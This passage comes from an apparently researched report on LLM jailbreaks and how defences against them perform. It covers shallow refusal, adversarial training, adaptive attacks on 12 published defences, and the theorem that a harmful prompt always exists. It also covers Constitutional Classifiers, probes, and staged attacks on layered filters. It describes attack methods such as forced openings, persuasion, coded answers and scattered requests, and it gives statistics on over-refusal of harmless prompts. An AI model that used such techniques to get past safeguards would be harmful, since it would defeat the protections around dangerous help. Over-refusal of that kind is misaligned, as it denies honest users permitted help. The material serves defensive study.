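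Later work found a more complicated structure, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and argued that researchers must account for nonlinear effects to tell separate mechanisms apart. Zhao and colleagues found different directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's internal state still marked the request as harmful.

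*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of requests that were too vague or that the model couldn't carry out. Yet moving the internal state along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that the refusal types share, with other features shaping the style of each type. The 2024 finding is therefore better as a description of what can switch refusal on or off than as a complete account of what leads a model to refuse.

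A model's recognition of harm can even grow while it is complying. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and read the model's internal state there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly that state distinguished it from a harmless one. The states at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. Aziz and colleagues also found that models recognised harm in less-used languages better than they refused it. Together, these results suggest that the link from recognition to output is shallow, rather than recognition itself.

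The form of an answer may weaken that link too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the refusal direction to study Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and reported that requiring the models to answer with a letter suppresses refusal. One possible cause is that a one-letter answer has no room for the usual opening.

### Do these results hold for closed models that reason first?

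Direct evidence from closed models supports the claim that knowledge survives, since Anthropic measured how well its own models performed when jailbroken, but there is no such evidence that safety training is shallow. Calculating *D*ₖ requires the probabilities of both the tuned model and its base model, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outsiders access to the base versions of their flagship models. The main KL measurements come from models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

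A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens assessing a request before the first word the user sees. An attack that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing then has to work despite whatever the model has already concluded. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can't turn this reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The interface also ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and by default newer accounts get an error if they send a block back after changing what came before it. Anthropic presents these as technical changes for developers, but they also give users less control over the text that precedes an answer.

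Open reasoning models offer a partial test of whether reasoning itself helps. In the study by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the six large models, but at least one of the supplied openings still worked for 75% of requests. Kimi K2 Thinking refused plain requests unusually well, yet a single kind of opening succeeded on more than 90%. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger ones were more vulnerable. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings but not openings written for that particular model. Reasoning can therefore make a model more robust, but not reliably.

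Safety fine-tuning can also change where a model is vulnerable. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking exploits how refusal weakens during long reasoning. This failure occurs many tokens into the output, so a theory about the first few tokens doesn't predict it.

The strongest closed models resist fixed attacks much better than Kimi. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But it attacked the companies' whole systems, including any classifiers around the model, and its testers couldn't write the start of the model's answer as they could with Kimi, so we can't tell from this result whether their safety training goes deeper than Kimi's.

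Shallow safety training also explains attacks on closed models well when the input makes the model start its response by complying. It explains persuasion less well, because persuasion works by giving the request an acceptable purpose. If the model treats that purpose as legitimate, nothing triggers a refusal at any point in the response, so training it to recover from a harmful opening wouldn't necessarily help.

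SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that refusal can change quickly in a closed model. Without the biological classifiers, an early version refused almost no requests about evading DNA screening, while its replacement refused all of them. This change is easier to explain if refusal is a learned behavior triggered by certain requests than if it reflects missing knowledge, but it doesn't show how many tokens into a reply that behavior extends.

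## Can more or better training close the gap?

Developers train their models to refuse known jailbreaks, and it works. The old disguises that Franco tried on recent Claude models almost never succeeded. Closing the gap permanently would take training that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The usual method for this comes from research on image classifiers.

### Training against the worst case

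*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks made against it. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average error. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

min_θ E[ max_{*t* ∈ *T*} *L*(*f*_θ(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ].

Here *f*_θ is the model with weights θ, *x* is an input, *y* is the correct output and *L* measures the error. *T* is the set of changes *t* that an attacker can make to *x* without changing the correct output. For a chat model, *x* might be a harmful request, *y* a refusal and *t* a way of rewriting the request.

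The formula describes two nested problems. In the inner one (max), the attacker looks for the rewriting that makes the model most likely to comply. In the outer one (min), the developer adjusts the weights to make the model refuse that rewriting. A different rewriting may then be the most effective, so the inner search starts again.

For images, *T* is simply every change no larger than ε, and following the gradient finds a damaging one in a few steps. Adversarial training has still had only modest results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an image classifier that other researchers trained adversarially on about 5 billion examples. It labelled 83.9% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 71% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps.

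With text, the inner search takes far more computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, the gradient-based method GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to optimise one suffix of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries per attack on one request. Attacking 1,000 training examples this way would take 256 million queries, and the attacks would start to become less effective as soon as the weights changed. Developers can reduce the computation by using a weaker search or reusing old attacks, but then they are no longer training against the worst case.

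More computing power would ease that problem but not the other one, which is that nobody can write down *T*. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a safety policy lets a developer judge whether a given rewriting still asks for something forbidden, but gives no efficient way to explore all the rewritings that do. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the known attacks and attackers find new ones.

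### How attack and defence scale

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from the computing power they use. It mostly studied classifiers built from language models, such as spam filters, because a program can check whether a classifier has made a mistake. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

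Attackers could still keep up with adversarial training by adding proportionally less computing power than defenders did. On the spam task, the computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate grew roughly as *D*ˢ, where *D* is the computing power used for adversarial training and *s* was below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computing power would only force the attacker to use twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, though none of their models was big enough to show that happening.

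Canale (2026) reanalysed their data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found a result more favourable to the defender. The computing power needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computing power for adversarial training, but ten times as much for pretraining. As a share of pretraining compute, adversarial training fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponent may be too low, because the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only five. Canale acknowledges this, and the four sizes that had the same number of rounds are too few to settle the question.

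Both analyses concern a fixed, known attack. When Howe and colleagues changed the attack after training, the protection only partly carried over. Models trained against suffixes also resisted suffixes found by a weaker method. When the researchers moved the adversarial text from the end of the input to nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. These changes are small compared with switching from a suffix to a persuasive story.

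The strength of the training attack mattered as well. In Canale's analysis, the stronger attack's success rate never fell to 10% against models trained only against random strings, however long they trained. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

An *adaptive attack* is one that its maker revises in response to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks in October 2025 to test 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attacker:

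- a gradient-based search, which needs access to the model's weights;
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which proposes attacks and updates its own weights according to how well they score;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks from earlier rounds;
- people, more than 500 of them, in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

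The researchers chose the attackers they thought would work against each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand. The table shows the best result they highlight for the automated attackers.

| Defence | How it works | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | 95% |
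| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Prompt injection | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
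| Data Sentinel | Runs a secret test on each input | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Prompt injection | 95% |

The human attackers did better still. The researchers compared them with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of defence, model and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each task and the search ran only once. But the best contestant who attempted all 29 still succeeded on 75%.

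Ten of the 12 defences faced prompt injections, so the direct evidence about jailbreaks comes from only two. The attackers also had more information than someone using a public chatbot. The reinforcement learning attacker had the method section of each defence's paper, and its scores used the probabilities the model gave to particular words. Contestants could watch the model's reasoning and actions. The researchers chose these conditions on the principle that a secure system should survive an attacker who knows how it works. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but are weaker evidence about how often they would fail in practice.

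The model behind the defence also made a large difference. With no added defence, the search succeeded on 100% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, the figures were 99% and 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also have broken GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

### The three defences trained on attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest of the 12 to adversarial training. Each trained a model to withstand attacks generated in advance, partly with fixed rules and partly by optimisation. The varied examples were meant to teach the model something general.

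Circuit Breakers trains the model to divert the internal states that would lead to a harmful answer, so the method shouldn't depend on what the prompt looks like. The reinforcement learning attacker still got harmful answers to every request it tried from HarmBench, the same collection that Best-of-N used.

StruQ trains a model to separate the user's instructions from the data it is working on. The test was whether text hidden in the data could make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, and the same attacker succeeded every time. At one point the attacker also raised its score by repeating the phrase, which showed little about the defence. Partly for this reason, the results were checked by hand.

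MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, allows the most informative comparison, because Nasr and colleagues also attacked the original model.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the evolutionary search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries before the first success | 14 | 37 |

The training looks like a sevenfold improvement against the fixed attack, but it made the adaptive attacker send only 23 more queries. It therefore gives far less protection than the fixed test suggests, although the extra queries could help a provider that blocks suspicious accounts quickly.

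Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in language models as in image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance failed once attackers adapted. Running the search inside the training loop, as the formula requires, did help image classifiers, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. For text, this approach still faces the earlier problems that the inner search takes a lot of computation and the contents of *T* are unknown.

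### The argument that a harmful prompt always exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that no training of this kind can succeed completely. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (*P*₋) and one well behaved (*P*₊). The probability of a text *s* is

*P*(*s*) = *a P*₋(*s*) + (1 − *a*) *P*₊(*s*),

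where *a* is the weight of the badly behaved part. Safety training makes *a* small, but not zero.

A prompt acts as evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule, once the model has read a prompt *s*, the odds that the badly behaved part will write the next sentence are

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [*P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*)].

If the prompt is much more typical of the badly behaved part, the second factor is large and can outweigh a tiny *a*. Let *b* be the least amount, on average, that each further sentence written by the badly behaved part adds to the logarithm of that factor. After *n* such sentences the factor is about *e*^(*bn*) or more, so the odds are even by the time

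*n* ≈ log(1/*a*)/*b*.

The prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of 1/*a*. With natural logarithms and *b* = 5, the prompt needs 1.4 sentences if the badly behaved part has a weight of 10⁻³, and 2.8 if it has a weight of 10⁻⁶. Training that makes that part a thousand times rarer only doubles the prompt's length here.

The full theorem guarantees more than even odds. The researchers score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they prove that a prompt of

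*n* = [log(1/*a*) + log(1/ε) + log 4]/*b*

sentences brings the model's expected score to within ε of the worst level that the badly behaved part is sure to reach. Only the first term depends on *a*. With ε = 0.1 and *b* = 5, reducing *a* from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lengthens the prompt from 2.1 sentences to 3.5, which is somewhat less than double.

This result implies that if training cuts the chance of success a thousandfold, an attacker who knows what kind of text the badly behaved part of the model produces only has to add another sentence or two to the prompt. An attacker who tries prompts at random would need about a thousand times as many attempts.

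Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to some common defences. A protective system prompt lengthens the attack in proportion to the prompt's length. Picking the best of *m* answers adds log *m* to the numerator, so choosing among 1,000 answers protects the model about as well as dividing *a* by 1,000. In a conversation, each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more text to overcome it.

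"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" also conjectures that safety training helps the attacker in one respect. Training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs. The paper estimates that *b*, which measures how easily the two can be told apart, was about five times larger for the safety-trained version of Llama 2 13B than for the pretrained one.

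### Do the assumptions hold?

Any model can be written as a mixture, because any probability distribution can be split in two. The substantial assumptions are that the badly behaved part stays bad after every prompt, and that each sentence adds evidence at a minimum rate *b*. If the evidence per sentence shrinks quickly enough, the total may never reach log(1/*a*), and then no prompt of this kind will work. A model that had learned to refuse a topic in every context wouldn't contain a suitable badly behaved part.

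Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract the two parts from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that in place of *P*₋. They estimated that log(1/*a*)/*b* was about three sentences, and the original model did start behaving badly at about that length. This supports the theory for one old model and for fairly mild behaviour (statements showing a disagreeable personality). The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a few rude remarks are much easier to get than several pages of correct technical instructions.

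The other weak point is that the proof shows a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the badly behaved part, which no attacker has. Using a fine-tuned copy as a substitute worked for Llama, but someone attacking Claude or GPT has no copy to fine-tune. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attempts, which is compatible with the theorem because the theorem sets no limit on how long the search might take. The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a classifier that reads the prompt first.

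The argument gives a reason not to treat a very low failure rate on ordinary requests as a measure of security, because *a* can fall a long way while the shortest successful prompt hardly grows. It doesn't prove that every deployed system can be broken in practice.

### Teaching models to reason about the rules

Developers can also try defenses that don't require a list of attacks. A model that checks each request against the rules before answering might handle attacks that were not in its training. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer, without any adversarial training.

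Giving models more time to think worked well on tasks with a clear right answer. In one set of tests, models had to solve arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a passage the models had been told to ignore. As thinking time increased, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. More thinking also usually improves a model's normal work, which other defences tend to make worse.

More thinking helped much less reliably on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking program the harmful questions from StrongREJECT, and it often found wordings that the rules didn't clearly forbid answering. Even human graders often disagreed about whether the answers were harmful. More thinking doesn't help much when the rule is unclear, and the researchers compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law more carefully but not to repair a vague one.

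Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As they raised the thinking limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B resisted rose from about 35% to about 75%. More thinking made almost no difference on plainly worded harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

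Wu and colleagues also found that when users can read the reasoning, longer reasoning is more likely to reveal something harmful. If each token has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ, the same formula as for repeated attempts. On harmful requests, the share of reasoning texts free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit on reasoning length rose. They caution that this isn't always a practical danger, because some large providers hide the reasoning, though a determined user may be able to extract parts of it.

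*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests why extra thinking helps some models more than others. It hypothesises that the benefit is greatest when an attacked input still resembles the training data, because the model can then recognise what its instructions require. Models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, would therefore gain the most. If this is right, thinking time can supplement safety training but can't replace it.

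Recent models are weak against the kinds of attack that reasoning does least to stop. A model that reasons before it answers should recognize an old disguise or cipher more easily than persuasion, which makes a request look permissible. Attackers can also exploit a model's long reasoning, as Chain-of-Thought Hijacking did.

### Removing the knowledge

The remaining option is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data before the model can learn it, as Moonshot tried with hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the terms of Wolf and colleagues, refusal training reduces *a*, the weight of the model's badly behaved part, while filtering tries to remove that part altogether. A jailbreak could still make a filtered model comply, but its answers on the filtered topics would be poor.

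Filtering training data works best for narrow technical subjects. Much of what makes a model useful to a fraudster, such as fluent and persuasive writing, comes from ordinary text that no developer would remove. A capable model may also work out missing steps from the remaining data, or find them in documents the attacker pastes into the prompt.

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, which researchers call *unlearning*. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields where stronger attacks have regularly defeated published methods.

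### Making refusal less fragile

Another weakness of safety training is that, in open models, a small share of the network's units, or *neurons*, produces much of the refusal behavior, and someone with the weights can switch those neurons off. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) describes ABS-Align, a method for spreading refusal across more neurons.

One training method first compares the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, to find the neurons whose activity differs most. It then fine-tunes the model to prefer safe answers while gradually switching those neurons off, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse by other means. Finally, it switches the original neurons back on, which leaves the model with both the old refusal mechanism and the new one. The process uses about 2,000 training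 examples.

The method was designed to resist attackers who have the model's weights, but it also helped against black-box attacks. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, averaged over ten fixed ways of rewriting 440 requests, including role-play and several kinds of persuasion.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 17.8% |
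| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The training data contained none of these attacks, so the gains suggest that the training generalised. They are still far from complete, since citing an expert's approval worked on 58% of requests to Qwen, down from 94%.

It is unclear how much of the black-box improvement comes from switching neurons off. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared ABS-Align with the same fine-tuning without that step, but only on Gemma and only against an attack that uses the weights. The attack's score fell from 0.71 to 0.52 with fine-tuning alone and to 0.23 with the full method. The study also used fixed rewritings, and its only adaptive attacker had access to the weights too.

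In the same study, Circuit Breakers did slightly better than ABS-Align on the ten rewritings, with an attack success rate of 16.1% on Llama 3 8B. Nasr and colleagues later defeated Circuit Breakers on every request, so doing well on a fixed test does not show that a defence will withstand adaptive attacks. Until someone runs an adaptive black-box attack on ABS-Align, its results are evidence only about known attacks, like the near-zero figures reported for the 12 defences before October 2025.

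### What the gains cost in refused harmless requests

A developer can reduce any attack success rate to zero by training the model to refuse everything. Evaluations therefore need to report *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside attack results. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured it with 100 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They also tested three rival fine-tuning methods.

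| Model and training | Black-box attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 41.6% | 2% |
| with W-DOOR | 35.4% | 9% |
| with ABS-Align | 13.2% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 48.3% | 5% |
| with Deep Refusal | 21.8% | 48% |
| with Circuit Breakers | 16.1% | 4% |
| with ABS-Align | 17.8% | 1% |

Deep Refusal more than halved the attack success rate, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless prompts. W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning, improved safety slightly but made refusals of harmless prompts more than four times as common. The other two methods did much better, so resisting these attacks doesn't require a large rise in over-refusal.

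The low figures call for some caution. With 100 prompts, 5% and 1% differ by only four answers. ABS-Align's training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest, and the training data for Circuit Breakers included all of them, so both models had trained on this kind of question. Deep Refusal had also trained on examples from XSTest and still did badly. A keyword search, which can miss evasive replies, determined which answers counted as refusals.

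Small percentages matter here because most users are honest. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, all using attacks like those in the table, and 10,000 harmless ones that sound alarming. At the measured rates, switching from the original Llama to Deep Refusal would stop about 27 more harmful answers but refuse about 4,300 more harmless requests. That tradeoff would be absurd for preventing insults but could be reasonable for preventing help with a biological weapon, which is one argument for training models to be strict in a few subjects instead of everywhere.

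Better training can reduce over-refusal of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, because the model can learn the difference between killing a computer process and killing a person. It can't reduce over-refusal of requests that an attacker and an honest professional would word identically, because adversarial training needs one right answer for each input.

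## What do safeguards around the model add, and where do they fail?

Safeguards outside the model can use more information than safety training can, including the whole exchange, the account's history and what the provider knows about the customer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented example, a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

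### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. The rules for allowed content are meant to limit over-refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier built on the same principle, explains that broad labels such as "violence" or "self-harm" work less well because they cover both harmful and legitimate text without defining the boundary between them.

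The researchers then used the rules to generate training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreaks to them, and a model invented further attacks. The researchers also added a large pool of ordinary harmless text. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

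The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checked what the user wrote. It also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the main model, because coded answers might get past the output classifier. The output classifier checked the answer token by token as the main model wrote it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Let *p*ₜ be the output classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops as soon as an estimate exceeds a threshold τ, so an answer of *T* tokens reaches the user in full only if

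max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_T) ≤ τ.

The longer an answer is, the more chances the classifier has to catch harmful content or raise a false alarm. The system also can't take back text the user has already seen. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on its highest estimate of harm so far, but they introduced this gradually because using it from the start could make training unstable.

### Two versions and two kinds of test

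Anthropic's best-known results come from two different versions of the system. Human attackers tested an early prototype in a programme with rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. They had to find a single approach that would get the system to answer ten questions about weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is at the cautious end of the range.

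None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product.

The later version of the classifiers covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. It also increased compute use by 23.7%. Jailbreaks generated by a program succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

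Some of those jailbreaks used techniques that the classifiers hadn't seen in training, but the researchers had prepared all of them in advance. The practical version was therefore tested less rigorously than the prototype, which people attacked for thousands of hours. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer of the prototype contributed, using a tenth of the participants' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference partly because participants had written the prompts to get past a model that already had it. Many had probably changed their questions so much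 that even the model without safety training gave little harmful detail.

Researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A safeguard can therefore fail even when its classifier is right, if the surrounding software doesn't stop the output.

Partial success has limited use in a project with many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step, roughly what the best participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed help with all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because an attack that works on one step will probably work on the rest.

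### Reading the question and the answer together

Each of the two classifiers saw only half of the exchange, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others that made the model disguise its answer so that it could look innocent without the question beside it. The attacks also made the answers worse, an example of the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4's score on a science exam fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack but only to 49% under another, so attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

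The researchers replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they then had a classifier that needed less computing power read every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because the first classifier didn't block anything itself.

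The final system uses an even cheaper first stage called a *linear probe*. As the main model writes, it computes a list of internal numbers *a*. The probe multiplies them by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The main model has already computed the activations *a*, so a probe that reads them adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the probe's score with the classifier's.

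The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
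| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system requires about 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% more for the 2025 classifiers.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about a quarter as often per query in the final system as in the first. If the final system had been no more secure than the first, testers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance.

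Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty participants had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Failure to find one in a bounty programme is therefore only moderate evidence that a system is secure.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 classifiers to 0.05%. In the comparison above, which used a newer version of the original design, refusals fell by a little under a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

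### What a wide margin costs

A developer can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold τ, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may unlock only low-risk help (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

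When Fable 5 launched, the system blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In tests, this cut the biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Much of the original over-refusal was therefore avoidable, although Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and other subjects where the same help could contribute to medicine or to a weapon.

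The later Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity. Its classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's.

Wide safety margins also make models harder to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A tester who doesn't notice the switch may credit Fable 5 with another model's score.

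### Why layers protect less than multiplication suggests

If three safeguard layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1³ of attacks, or 1 in 1,000, get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a trick that fools every layer, and that each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the others. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results as before. But the share of attacks that gets past all three is

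0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%,

about 50 times higher. An attacker who discovers the trick can use it every time and will always get through.

For two layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the general formula is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With miss rates of 10%, both layers miss 1% of attacks if ρ is 0 and 5.5% if ρ is 0.5. A developer can therefore gain more from a layer that makes different mistakes than from one that makes slightly fewer.

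Cunningham and colleagues found evidence for this in about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. The probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weighting of the scores using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but averaging the two scores did nearly as well.

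*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on a system built from open models, with an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter. Ordinary attacks, including persuasion and Best-of-N, never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests about weapons. STACK, a staged attack designed for layered systems, succeeded on 71% of them. When the researchers developed STACK on one system and used it on another that they couldn't inspect, it succeeded on 33%.

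Against the model alone, STACK did worse than the persuasion attack. Its advantage came entirely from getting past the filters, so the 0% result showed more about how poorly the ordinary attacks suited a layered system than about how secure the system was.

The test system was weaker than a commercial one in some ways and stronger in others. Its models were probably much smaller, and McKenzie and colleagues didn't train their filters on large amounts of synthetic data. But they let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real product could. For the 71% result, the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt.

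McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding that information by giving every refusal the same form and response time. They also advise against using publicly available models as filters, because an attacker can practise on the public copy. The 33% transfer result suggests that these measures would help but wouldn't be enough, so they also recommend testing the whole system with attacks designed for all its layers.

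Keeping safeguards secret can deny honest users information they need. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development, then apologised and made them visible after complaints. As a partial compromise, a provider can tell users that it blocked a request without revealing which component blocked it, though even this helps some attackers.

### Watching accounts as well as messages

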